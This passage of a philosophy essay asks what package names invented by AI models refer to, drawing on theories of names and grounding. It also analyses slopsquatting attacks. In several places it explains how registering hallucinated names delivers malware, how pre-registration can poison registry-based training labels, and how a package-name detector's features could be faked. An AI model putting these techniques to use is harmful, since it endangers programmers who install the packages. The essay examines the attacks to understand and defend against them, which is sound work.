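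However, an install command usually has two receivers, because a programmer reads the answer before pip processes the command. If pip counts as the receiver, the name refers to the value of *H*, but if the programmer does, it may well refer to Hugging Face's tool. The programmer seems the better candidate, because it is plausible that receivers can give words a meaning only if they understand those words, and pip does not.

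A defender of the registry view can answer that programmers rely on the registry to determine what a name stands for. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they rely on others who can. Many programmers know little more about a package than its name and the task they need it for, so they might rely on PyPI in the same way. In that case, a theory based on the programmer's understanding would give the value of *H* after all.

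This reliance has limits. A programmer who installs huggingface-cli and finds an empty package will naturally conclude that the model got the name wrong, not that it recommended an empty package. Someone who relied entirely on PyPI to determine what the name refers to would have no basis for saying the model got it wrong.

### The attacker's package

The difficulty is more serious when an attacker registers the package. Someone registered the invented npm name with malware, and npm later replaced the malware with a placeholder. If the name refers to whatever is registered under it when a user runs the command, then the same saved answer from a model would have recommended nothing at first, then malware, and finally a placeholder.

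A victim would say that the model recommended a package that did not exist and that an attacker took advantage of the mistake. To say this, the victim has to distinguish what the model recommended from what the command installed, but the registry view treats them as the same thing.

The view can avoid this result by determining the referent as of the time the model wrote the answer. But an invented name by definition has no bearer then, so *H* is undefined for every invented name, and the view gives the same answer as the view that such names refer to nothing. The first view also no longer explains what happens when somebody runs the command.

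It is better to treat *H* as an account of what install commands do. If someone writes down a doctor's phone number for a friend and gets one digit wrong, the telephone network will connect the friend to a stranger, and might connect a later caller to somebody else if the number changes hands. None of these people is the doctor the note recommends.

Outside software, it is often unclear what *H* would be. For example, no registry assigns each personal name to a single person. If a model invents an expert with an unusual name, and parents later happen to give their daughter that name, the model's answer was not about her.

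Court cases have official identifiers, but an invented citation can combine identifiers from different cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers relied on a decision called "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which ChatGPT had invented. The volume and page number in the citation belonged to an unrelated decision, and the docket number belonged to another case. Someone looking up the citation would have found a different case depending on which identifier they used, and the lawyers' argument was about neither of them.

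For academic papers, the nearest thing to a registry may be a database such as Google Scholar, where citations alone can create a record. If such a record were enough for a title to refer to something, scholars who cited Williamson's nonexistent article by mistake could have given its title a referent just by repeating the mistake.

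## When someone registers the name: a change of reference or a second name

Suppose that a model recommends a package called N, which does not exist, and a stranger later registers a package under that name. Either the model's name now refers to the stranger's package, or the stranger has introduced a second name with the same spelling. If there is only one name, a warning that N is malicious continues the history of use that began with the model's answer, and we can ask when in that history the name came to refer to the package. If there are two names, the warning is unrelated to the model's answer, just as a remark about David Hume is unrelated to David Kaplan, although both are called "David".

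### The name that moved to an island

The British philosopher Gareth Evans raised a similar problem for Kripke in a 1973 paper, *The Causal Theory of Names*. His main example comes from an old book on place names, according to which "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied a corrupted form of the name to the island. Polo presumably meant to use the word as his informants did, which is what Kripke requires of someone who learns a name. A chain of uses therefore leads from today's speakers back to the mainland, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

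It is also hard to find anyone who baptized the island. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, points out that Polo never saw it. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came across it around 1500 and called it Saint Lawrence. His maps probably showed a large island labelled "Madagascar" somewhere in the region, but people applied that name to this island only later. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, dates the decisive change to the 16th century.

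Evans's other example is imaginary. A baby christened Jack sleeps in a cot marked "Jack". Somebody puts another baby in the cot by mistake, and from then on everyone calls the second baby Jack, believing they are still using the name for the first.

In both examples a name seems to pass from one bearer to another. But N had no bearer before the stranger's package, so the package is the only candidate for what N refers to. Some of the replies to Evans therefore work better for packages than for islands.

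### One name that changes its reference

Kripke replied in an appendix to his published lectures. People use names to communicate, so they normally intend to use a name as they received it. But today's speakers also intend to talk about a certain island, and Kripke thought this present intention overrides the name's distant link to the mainland.

Burgess explains the difference between "Madagascar" and "Gödel" by distinguishing *de re* intentions, which are about a particular thing, from *de dicto* ones, which are about whatever certain words apply to. Islanders who say "Madagascar" mean the island they live on. Someone who knows only that Gödel proved a theorem has no other particular man in mind to whom the name could shift. A programmer who installs the stranger's package and complains that "N won't open my files" is more like the islanders, because the complaint is about the software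 now on the programmer's computer.

Michael Devitt's *Designation* (1981) explains how such intentions could change what a public name refers to. In Devitt's view, a name's link to its bearer depends on more than the baptism. People connect the name to its bearer again whenever they use the name because they are dealing with the bearer itself. This is known as multiple grounding.

To illustrate the theory, Michaelson pretends that Dias and his crew called the island "Madagascar" as soon as they saw it. They would have used the word with two thoughts in mind, one about the mainland, a thought that came with the name, and one about the island in front of them. Calling the island "Madagascar" would have been a mistake at first. But if enough people had kept making it, the name's reference would have become indeterminate for a time and then shifted to the island.

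Michaelson objects that this account resembles an election in which nobody knows how much each vote counts. The account also implies that sailors who had lived on the island for months might still have been making false statements about the mainland. Neither objection is strong in the case of N, because N has no earlier groundings for the new ones to outweigh. A single programmer's dealings with the package might be enough to connect the name to it.

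In *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death, Evans later distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers use the name in their dealings with its bearer, so they can add new information about the bearer. Consumers have to rely on what producers have found out. For example, a child's parents are producers of the child's name, while a colleague of theirs who has only heard about the child is a consumer.

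The developers who copied the react-codeshift skill files behaved like consumers, but they had no producers to rely on. Whoever registers a package becomes the first producer, and others who run or examine it can become producers too. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, objects that Evans assumes producers have something to deal with, although many names have no bearer. Evans's distinction is therefore better at explaining how N can begin to refer than at explaining what people were doing with the name before.

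Experiments offer some support for Evans and Devitt. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2022) found that ordinary people's judgments provide evidence against Kripke's account and provisional evidence for a "causal source" view. On this view, a word refers to whatever caused people to associate certain information with it, even if the information is wrong. Before the registration, what people believed about N came from a model's answer and not from any package, so on this view the name referred to nothing. But the study tested words for natural kinds, such as "gold", and people may judge names differently.

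### Two names with one spelling

In *Words* (1990), Kaplan asks whether he and David Hume have the same name. He answers that they share a generic name, "David", a kind of template that refers to nobody. Each man also has his own name made from that template, which Kaplan calls a "common currency" name and Sainsbury calls a "specific" name. A later use of "David" belongs to Hume's name because it descends from the occasion when Hume received that name, through people who each intended to repeat the word; sounding or looking the same is not enough.

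Sainsbury concludes from this that "Madagascar" never changed its reference. Polo tried to join his informants' practice but accidentally started a new one. The adults who called the second baby Jack did the same. Sainsbury also distinguishes specific names by what they refer to, so none of them can change bearers.

That nearly settles the matter by definition. Eleven years earlier, in *The Same Name*, Sainsbury had distinguished names by their origins alone and concluded that a name can change its reference. Kripke's book contains support for both positions. Its appendix allows a name's reference to shift, but Sainsbury finds the stricter way of counting names near the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the name with exactly one bearer is a technical device that semantic theory needs. If so, part of the dispute is about how to count names.

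Stojnić (2021), in *Just Words*, argues that there are two words. She thinks a word begins when somebody coins it, and an utterance uses that word if it comes from an entry in the speaker's memory that goes back to that coining. People can coin a word without noticing. When Europeans began to use "Madagascar" for the island and relied on each other to do the same, they created a new word with the sound and spelling of an old one. Most people today have never encountered the old word, so they cannot use it.

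Her evidence comes from sentences in which one word would have to have two meanings. English "parent" and Italian "parente" both come from Latin "parēns", but "parente" means a relative. Even people who speak both languages cannot hear "All relatives are parents" as true by taking "parents" in the Italian sense, though they should be able to if "parent" and "parente" were a single word with two meanings.

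Stone and Stojnić apply the same test to Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. They think the owner has coined a homonym, a different word with the same spelling. "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot mean that the emperor lost the battle and the aardvark needs a bath. They deny, as they do for Marion Starlight, that the owner's intention determines what the new name refers to.

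The test is less informative for N than for "Napoleon", which we can use to talk about either the emperor or the aardvark. "N reads old spreadsheets and steals passwords" can't mean that the model's package reads spreadsheets and the stranger's steals passwords. But the model's package does not exist, so the first half of the sentence would be about nothing even if there were two names.

Stojnić's theory may even imply that the stranger's name is the only one. She thinks that when several people independently try to coin the same word, the word exists only once their community has started to use it. Few people see a model's answer in a private conversation, and if nobody repeats the word before the stranger registers the package, the model has probably not coined a name. The case of react-codeshift is different because the name had spread widely before anyone registered it. Stojnić allows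 that a coining can fail to give a word a meaning, so react-codeshift could have been a word without a bearer.

In *Words, articulations, and utterance plans*, Gasparri (2026) argues that there are counterexamples to theories like Stojnić's, which explain the use of a word by how the speaker retrieves it from memory. This criticism would not affect Stojnić's point about communities, because that point concerns how words begin, not how speakers retrieve them.

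### Letting later events decide

Causal theorists usually assume that what a use of a name refers to doesn't depend on anything that happens afterward. Michaelson rejects this assumption. Using a name is an event, and some facts about events depend on what happens later. For example, Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first scat singing only because other musicians took up the style.

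What people do after a wrong use of a name can determine whether it was just a mistake or the start of a new practice. If people come to use the name routinely to coordinate their thoughts and actions around some object, Michaelson counts the use that was the first significant step in that direction as a baptism, even if the speaker did not intend one.

This might suggest that the model's answer referred to the stranger's package after all. If the stranger took the name from the model, and users install the package on the model's advice, the answer was arguably the first significant step. But Michaelson hesitates to say this even about Polo. Because of Polo's book, mapmakers drew a large island and labelled it "Madagascar" for centuries, but Polo had no way of thinking about that particular island. If the wind had carried Dias elsewhere, another island, perhaps Ngazidja in the Comoros, might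 now be called Madagascar. Michaelson therefore prefers to date the practice from Dias, who reached the island.

By the same reasoning, the stranger who registered "N" started the practice of using it for the package. The case for crediting the model is weaker than the case for crediting Polo, because the island at least existed when Polo wrote about it.

A retroactive referent would do little to make the model's answer correct anyway. Suppose an honest programmer registers N in March and publishes a program that does read old spreadsheets. Even if the model's answer in January referred to that program, its claim that users could install the program then was false.

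Michaelson also suggests, more usefully, that a confused speaker can take part in two practices at once. On his preferred version of the story, when the crew first called the island "Madagascar", they were continuing the old practice and also starting a new one. We can say what they were referring to relative to either practice, but there may be no answer overall.

This also lets him agree with most philosophers about a related thought experiment. They think that if someone secretly moved a hermit from Madagascar to an exact copy of the island on another planet, the hermit would go on talking about the original for quite some time.

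The programmer who installs the stranger's package and then writes "N won't open my files" is confused in the same way as the crew. The remark is about nothing if we take it as continuing the model's advice, but it is true if we take it to be about the newly installed software.

### Five uses of N

A more detailed version of the example shows how far the theories disagree:

- **10 January:** A model tells a user to install N to read old spreadsheet files. No package has that name.
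- **2 February:** The user copies the advice into a README, the file that introduces a software project to its readers.
- **15 March:** A stranger who has seen the name in the model's answers registers it and uploads a program that steals passwords.
- **1 April:** A second model recommends N for reading spreadsheets. Its training ended before January and it can't look anything up, so it has invented the name independently.
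- **20 April:** A security company that has examined the stranger's program publishes a warning: "N is malicious."

None of these philosophers discusses package names, so the table applies their theories to a new case. It lists what "N" refers to in each use, and the last column shows whether the warning and the README contain the same name.

| Theory | Model's answer | README | Registration | Second model's answer | Warning | Same name in README and warning? |
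|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke, with the appendix | Nothing | Nothing | The package | Nothing | The package | Possibly |
| Devitt | Nothing | Nothing | The package | Nothing | The package | Possibly |
| Evans, producers and consumers | Nothing | Nothing | The package | Nothing | The package | Possibly |
| Kaplan | Nothing | Nothing | The package | Nothing | The package | No |
| Stojnić | Nothing | Nothing | The package, once others use the name for it | Nothing | The package | No |
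| Michaelson, if the practice begins with the stranger | Nothing | Nothing | The package | Nothing | The package | No, a new practice |
| Michaelson, if it begins with the first model | The package | The package | The package | Nothing | The package | Yes |

Almost the only difference between the theories is how many names there are. The first model's answer has a referent only under the version of Michaelson's theory that he does not favor.

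The second model's answer refers to nothing because the model invented the name without any connection to the package. If it had learned the name from the package's page on PyPI, it would resemble one of Evans's consumers, and its answer would plausibly be a false statement about the stranger's program. On the registry view, the answer is about that program no matter how the model came up with the name.

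Churilov discusses a training method that checks each package name against a registry to teach models to stop inventing packages. The researchers who proposed it warn that attackers could defeat it by registering invented names in advance, so that the check counts them as real. A model trained this way might keep recommending N because of the stranger's package, but have learned only that the package exists. On Kripke's theory, that is probably not enough for the model's use of N to refer to the package, since whoever picks up a name must also intend to use it as others do.

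An older example of Sainsbury's helps explain the last column of the table. In 1844 George W. Wright named a town in Texas "Paris". He made no mistake, and the French city kept its name, so Sainsbury contrasts this with the usual story about "Madagascar", in which an error changed what the name referred to.

The stranger who registers N is like Wright. The stranger knows what the package is and deliberately names it with an existing word. This creates a second name, or the first if the model's answer did not coin one. The victims are more like Polo, because they think they are still using the name the model gave them but apply it to the stranger's program.

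Registration by itself therefore does not change what the model's name refers to. The victims' mistakes may change it later, in the way Devitt describes. The two names would then have the same bearer, and there would be little reason to distinguish them.

The difference matters more when a name already has a bearer, as huggingface-cli did. Before Lanyado's upload, many programmers had run the command with that name and talked about it, so on Devitt's theory the name was firmly grounded in Hugging Face's tool. Most people who installed Lanyado's package presumably thought they were getting the tool and had little reason to talk about an empty package, so on this theory his upload would hardly have affected what the name referred to. Kaplan and Stojnić would instead say that the package had a separate name with the same spelling.

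### Agloe and the reasons for registering a name

In the 1930s the General Drafting Company, an American mapmaker, put a fictitious place called Agloe on its map of New York State, at a road junction in the Catskill Mountains. The name combined the initials of the company's founder, Otto G. Lindberg, and his assistant, Ernest Alpers. The company included it to expose competitors who copied the map.

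According to the usual account, someone opened a shop at the junction in the 1950s and called it the Agloe General Store, because that was the name on the map. When Rand McNally later put Agloe on a map, General Drafting suspected its competitor of copying the name. Rand McNally could reply that the place was real, since there was a shop there. The shop eventually closed, but the name was still on Google Maps in the early 2010s.

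Agloe is a better example than N of a single name that acquires a bearer. The shopkeeper apparently trusted the map and meant to use the name the place already had. Nobody set out to introduce a new name, although Stojnić would say that people did so without noticing when they began to call the place Agloe. The dispute between the mapmakers also shows that a word's history doesn't always determine what it refers to. The name on Rand McNally's map ultimately came from General Drafting's invention, but by then it referred to a real place.

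An attacker who registers an invented name knows that it has no bearer and relies on other people not knowing. The attack works because the victims, like the shopkeeper, trust what they have read, and that trust could connect the model's name to the attacker's package.

A defender registers the name to prevent this. When Eriksen published an empty package as react-codeshift, the name came to belong to that package on npm, but people who discuss the case are mostly interested in the tool that never existed. Registering a name defensively does not mean that the tool will ever be built. Sainsbury describes a couple who plan to call their daughter Jane and talk about painting Jane's room, but never have a child. "Jane" never refers to anyone, even though the couple planned to have a daughter, whereas Eriksen had no plans to build react-codeshift.

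A product owner such as Instant adopts the name because people or models are already using it. This is close to what the shopkeeper did, except that Instant knew `tx.create` did not exist before adding it. Holovaty's importer at Soundslice is similar, though ChatGPT had described the feature without naming it.

Whether someone registers the name to steal passwords, protect users or sell software makes no direct difference to what it refers to. Parents who name their daughter after a rich aunt in the hope of an inheritance have still given their daughter that name. On the theories in the table, reference depends on whether somebody uses the name for a particular thing and, on some of them, whether other people do the same. Registry data often do not reveal the motive anyway.

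Motive can still matter indirectly, because it affects how many people keep using the name for the package. A product owner maintains the software and gives customers a reason to talk about it, while a defender's empty package gives people almost no reason to. A malicious package may soon disappear from the registry, but security researchers keep a record of it. For example, the models in Churilov's study generate ten names that once belonged to malware on PyPI, and a public database still lists the deleted packages by name. Anyone who reads those records can use the names to talk about the packages, so an attacker's package may well give a name a more lasting reference than a defender's does.

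## Grounding, and what looking a name up adds

When a model recommends numpy, a real package that programmers have discussed for years, its answer seems to be about that package. Some philosophers deny this. If they are right, none of a model's words refer to anything, so "react-codeshift" is not a special case. The dispute is about grounding, the connection between a system's words or internal states and things outside it. An invented name has no package to connect to at first, but a model that can query a registry may find one.

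### Luke and the ants

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two patterns that look alike. Ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends that sentence in a text message. The tracks aren't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The message is false, because Gödel proved the theorem.

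Luke's only information about Peano comes from a one-sentence article that was wrong, so that information can't explain why his message is about Peano. On the causal-historical theory, it is about Peano because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to him, whereas the ants didn't get the name from anyone.

Many people argue that a model's words can't refer because the model has only received text, and the shapes of words don't determine what the words are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the training text is more than shapes, because people wrote it using names with a history that leads back to particular things. A speaker can rely on that history without knowing it. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would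 accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models' words refer. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. It may also require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They warn against demanding more of models than of children.

An invented name refers to nothing, whether or not the model belongs to the community. If the model belongs as fully as Luke does, its "numpy" refers to numpy, but its "react-codeshift" still refers to nothing, because nobody had used that name for anything. Luke would be in the same position if he had made up a mathematician. A name doesn't get its bearer from its parts, so it doesn't help that React is a real programming library. Mill's example was Dartmouth, which would keep its name even if the river Dart no longer reached the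 sea there.

### Training in place of intention

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models' names refer even if models have no mental states. Kripke requires anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it as earlier speakers did. Koch thinks this requirement is meant to exclude cases like naming a pet Napoleon, where someone gives an old name a new use. Anything else that keeps later uses continuous with earlier ones would serve the same purpose.

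People ensure this continuity by intending, when they first learn a name, to use it as others do. After that, Koch argues, it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently. In a model, training takes the place of this intention, because developers build the model to use words as people used them in the training texts.

This explains how a model could inherit the reference of "numpy", but an invented name has no reference to inherit. Koch also allows that a model could introduce a name by describing what it refers to, and that users could then adopt the name. An agent does something similar when it writes a script, saves it as `clean_dates.py` and uses that name for the rest of a task. A model that writes `pip install react-codeshift` isn't introducing a name, because the command makes sense only if somebody has already given a package that name.

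Some invented names also raise a doubt about how well training preserves reference. If a model learned the name of a real JavaScript package and then offered it as a Python package, it used an old name in a new way without deciding to. Koch could answer that the name still refers to the JavaScript package and that the model gave bad advice about installing it. That is plausible unless the model produced the same string independently of the JavaScript package's name.

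### Whether a history is enough

Ostertag objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history can't determine its reference unless the history includes speakers' intentions. Kripke's account includes these intentions, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave them out when they suggest that history alone might be enough.

Ostertag's main example is "water". Mandelkern and Linzen explain that it refers to H₂O, and not to some other liquid that looks like water, because H₂O was the liquid involved when people developed the use of the word. But wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, so the word's history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem either, because what they count as water depends on the experiment. Ordinary water is fine for a warm water bath, but may not be for measuring the effects of different isotopes.

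The same problem arises for package names. The history of "huggingface-cli" includes a command, the package huggingface_hub that contained it, and the company that made both. All three were involved whenever somebody ran the command, so we can't determine from history alone which of them the string refers to when a model writes it after `pip install`.

Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if speakers could refer without deferring to others, but he doubts that either condition holds. His objection is less of a problem for Koch, who can say that people's intentions settled what a name referred to when they introduced it, so training only has to pass on the result. But that reply doesn't help with a name the model invented, because no person introduced it for anything.

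### Meaning that readers supply

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) draw the more sweeping conclusion stated in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean the equipment. Her sentence is true on that interpretation, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. If so, a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean even when her audience understands something else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, so "bat" in a model's output means neither the animal nor the equipment.

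Their case against even implicit intentions in models is uneven. One argument is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever sense is meant. That is true at the first step of the computation, but later steps adjust the vector according to the surrounding words.

A better argument starts from an imagined language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people had written the same training texts in that language, the model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models are not sensitive to meaning. But a similar argument applies to Luke. If everyone had always called Gödel "Peano", Luke could have read the same article and sent the same message, which would then have been about Gödel and true. On the causal-historical theory, two speakers can be exactly alike internally and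 still refer to different things. The remaining difference between Luke and the model is that Luke intends to use the name as others do, an intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Ostertag, consider essential.

They say a model's output seems meaningful because it has what they call "ersatz" meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the interpretation from which they expect to learn the most. Under that interpretation, "huggingface-cli" refers to Hugging Face's tool. Before Eriksen's upload, no interpretation of "react-codeshift" would have given readers a package to install.

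On this view, neither a real package name nor an invented one refers to anything when it appears in a model's output, and the two differ in what readers can do with them. One problem with the view is that advice to install numpy is, strictly speaking, no more correct than advice to install react-codeshift. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that readers do better if they treat the first as true and the second as false.

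### Grammar and design

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks there is an easier way to show that models' words refer. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain language and grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, and the words would keep their Swahili meaning. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not be words. Because models are clearly sensitive to grammar, Green argues that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

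Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that even a phatic act requires an intention, since someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go". His second objection is more relevant to invented names. Suppose a competent English speaker makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to the speaker, somebody really has that name. Green's account seems to imply that the speaker has referred to this person, which is clearly wrong.

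Green might answer that a name so few people know is not part of English. That answer is harder to give for a name in a large public registry. In the earlier example of the spreadsheet package N, the second model invents the name independently after a stranger has registered it. That model's use of "N" is no more connected to the stranger's package than the made-up "Buguhajorishka" is to the real person.

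Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, also rejects Koch's claim that training connects a model to chains of speakers, because training uses people's writing only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's statements about how it works, which are weak evidence, but the comparison with counting words doesn't depend on them.

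Wheeler nevertheless thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to produce true answers. A thermostat has no intentions, but the sentence it displays, "The temperature is 70.3 F", can be true because its makers designed it to display the correct temperature.

This explains why an invented package name is a mistake rather than fiction. People build coding assistants to recommend software that exists. But that purpose doesn't pick out any particular package. A faulty thermostat's reading is still about the kitchen it's in because its sensor is there, whereas "react-codeshift" had no such connection to any package. Wheeler adds that models treat names rather like descriptions. If so, the usual problems of descriptivism return whenever nothing fits the description or several packages fit equally well.

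### Five kinds of grounding

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that people often confuse different kinds of grounding when they ask whether a model is grounded. They distinguish five kinds, which Rhee (2026) summarizes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. The table adds an example of each.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "numpy" and the package |
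| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and perception or action | "keyboard" and the feel of typing |
| Relational | Words and other words | "numpy" and "array" |
| Communicative | What the people in a conversation understand | Two programmers make sure they mean the same package |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | "numpy" and what someone remembers about its functions |

An invented name can seem well connected without having referential grounding. By January 2026, "react-codeshift" had relations to many other words, and developers could have discussed it without misunderstanding each other. The skill files even described in detail what the package supposedly did, although no such package existed.

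On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, referential grounding has two conditions. First, an internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to things in the world. Roughly, the state must depend on how those things are, so that it carries information about them. Second, a process of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They deny both that grounding requires direct contact with the world through senses or a body and that relations among words are sufficient for it.

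Tree rings meet only the first condition. They carry information about a tree's age, but trees do not have rings for that purpose. A car's fuel gauge meets both, because its makers chose the mechanism to show how much fuel is left. The second condition also makes error possible. A gauge that sticks at "full" misrepresents the fuel level, but a missing ring does not misrepresent the tree's age.

For "numpy", it is fairly clear how a model could meet the first condition. The package influenced what people wrote about it, and their writing influenced the model's weights. The second condition is more controversial. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that training selects only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has would be about how tokens go together. For a package that does not exist, the first condition already fails, because no state of the model can carry information about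 what the package is like.

### What a lookup connects the model to

Suppose a model can send a package name to PyPI and read the response before it finishes its answer. A name it has just invented is no better grounded until the response arrives, because the model would have sent the same request whether or not the package existed.

After the lookup, the model's internal states depend on what PyPI returned. The model may apologize if it receives a 404 error, or describe the package if it receives a record. It therefore meets the first condition with respect to the record. The record may also give it some information about the package, such as when the owner last released a version.

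Whether it meets the second condition depends on its training. If developers rewarded the model for completing tasks that required it to use what a lookup returned, the training plausibly gave some internal states the function of carrying that information. This holds even if this particular name never came up, just as a fuel gauge can show that a tank is a third full even if its makers never tested it at that level.

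The model does not meet the conditions if a separate program checks the name against the registry and only discards bad answers, because the model's states do not depend on the registry.

So a model can meet both conditions for a name it looks up, but only after it gets the response. Suppose it has already written that a package called N reads old spreadsheet files. It then looks up N, finds a package and leaves the sentence unchanged. Nothing about that package led the model to write the sentence. If the model then reports N's latest version number from the record, that statement is about the package it found.

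### Existence and fit

A successful lookup shows that something has the name, but not that it is the thing the model described. In the notation used earlier, the lookup establishes only that *H*(*s*, *r*, *t*) is defined. The user also needs the package to fit the model's description.

After Lanyado uploaded his empty package, a program that checked only whether the name existed would have approved the install command for huggingface-cli. But a model that read the record might have noticed that the package had no description, which is odd for a major AI company's main tool.

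Comparing the record with the model's answer is therefore better than checking whether the package exists, but an attacker can prepare for this too. Whoever registers a package also writes its description, so an attacker who has seen the model's answer can copy the model's description into the record. Evidence that the attacker can't write is more useful, such as Hugging Face's own documentation, which gives huggingface_hub as the package to install.

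A failed lookup doesn't settle what the model's text was about either, because the name may still belong to a module, like cv2, or to a package in a private registry.

### Training on the registry's answers

Spracklen, Aghazadeh, Koushanfar and Jadliwala developed a training method that labels a package name valid if the registry has it and invented if it does not, so nobody has to judge each name by hand. Attackers could defeat the method by registering invented names in advance, because it would then label those names valid.

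Suppose a model often recommends a nonexistent package N. If the developers check the registry in February, N counts as invented, and training makes the model less likely to recommend it. If an attacker registers N in March and the developers check in April, the same recommendation counts as valid, so training no longer discourages it and may make it more frequent. By registering the name, the attacker has changed what the model learns without altering the model or its training text.

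The attacker can find good candidates by asking the model enough programming questions.

Well-meant registrations can have the same effect. Eriksen's defensive upload of react-codeshift would protect people from malware, but a simple existence check would then count the package as valid. A model trained on that label could learn to recommend it for updating React code, which would make the false advice more common.

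Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition helps explain the failure. This training selects for registered package names, even when an attacker registered them. Any internal state that acquires a function through this training therefore has the function of tracking whether a package is registered, not whether it is safe or does what the user needs.

How much this matters depends on who registers the names. People register few of the names that models invent, so ordinary registrations would spoil few labels. But an attacker could target the names that models recommend most often.

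Developers could reduce the danger by using an older copy of the registry, or by checking when each package first appeared, as Churilov did, but they would then wrongly count some legitimate new packages as invented. An attacker might also have found the name earlier by querying an older model, since different models invent many of the same names.

### A detector that also checks registered names

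Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu designed the detector in *Names Can Hurt* to catch bad package names that would pass an existence check. It first checks whether each name exists on PyPI. If a name does, a second program, called a classifier, estimates from the package's name and record whether the package is suspicious.

The classifier is a random forest that combines the results of 400 simple decision trees. It uses ten features. Eight concern the name, such as its length, whether it contains words like "super" or "magic", and how closely it resembles one of 15,000 popular package names. The other two are the number of maintainers in the package's record and whether the record links to GitHub.

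If the detector flags a name, the system asks the model again at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. If the second attempt also fails, the system passes the request to a larger model. As described, the system does not tell the model what PyPI returned, so the lookup gives the model itself no grounding.

Raj and Sahu tested the system on 300 programming requests, about a third of which they wrote to provoke inventions. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced code that passed the detector on the first attempt for 186 requests and on a second attempt for another 28. The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, received 85 of the remaining requests and produced an acceptable answer to 14. In all, 228 requests, or 76 percent, ended with code that the detector accepted.

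The small model succeeded within two attempts on all 20 data-engineering requests, but it failed on 73 percent of the requests in the hardest group. The two models often invented the same names, which Raj and Sahu attribute to the models' shared training. They suggest using a larger model from a different family but did not test this.

The 76 percent figure measures how often the detector found nothing to flag, not how often the packages were right. Raj and Sahu also report that the small model's failure rate fell from 79 percent of requests to 28.7 percent. But the 79 percent comes from an early version of the detector that mistook ordinary words such as "github" for package names. Much of the improvement is therefore a drop in false alarms, and the model may not have invented fewer names at all.

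In 90 of the 179 cases where the detector flagged a name, PyPI already had a package under that name. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the model's bad recommendations were for names that already belonged to squatters or low-quality lookalike packages. They admit that they did not check each package, and some may be legitimate projects with few users.

Their list of flagged names gives a stronger reason for doubt. The name pil alone accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage account for another 18. All six are the correct names of modules in well-known projects. For example, programmers install Pillow but load it as PIL. The detector collects names from lines that load modules as well as from install commands, so many of these flags may concern correct code. Its list of module names can't prevent this, because the detector never checks it when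 a name is on PyPI.

The same confusion can affect names that are not on PyPI. Raj and Sahu count pkg-resources as an invention, but pkg_resources is a module that came with setuptools, one of the most common Python packages, for many years.

An existence check can still approve a package that nobody was looking for. Ten of Raj and Sahu's requests were for packages they had made up. The model offered only one of these under the requested name and usually suggested a real alternative. But when they asked for fastyamlparser, it recommended fastyaml, which happened to be on PyPI. The classifier gave fastyaml a 99 percent probability of being fake.

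The classifier was more complicated than necessary. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link provide 82 percent of its signal. A rule that flags a package only if it has no maintainers and no GitHub link did just as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against 0.98 for the random forest. (F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a detector misses bad names or flags good ones.) These scores are uncertain, because the test data for each model contained only 2 to 12 bad names.

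Both features are fairly easy to fake, and neither is entirely reliable. An attacker can create a GitHub page and link to it, and Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against attackers who do this. PyPI's public interface usually shows no maintainers, even for real projects. A new package may look suspicious for months, and an abandoned one can still look trustworthy after someone else takes it over.

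None of the ten features compares the package with what the model wrote about it. If a model recommends a popular, well-maintained package for a task the package can't perform, the detector will approve the recommendation.

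## What truthfulness requires of a sentence with an invented name

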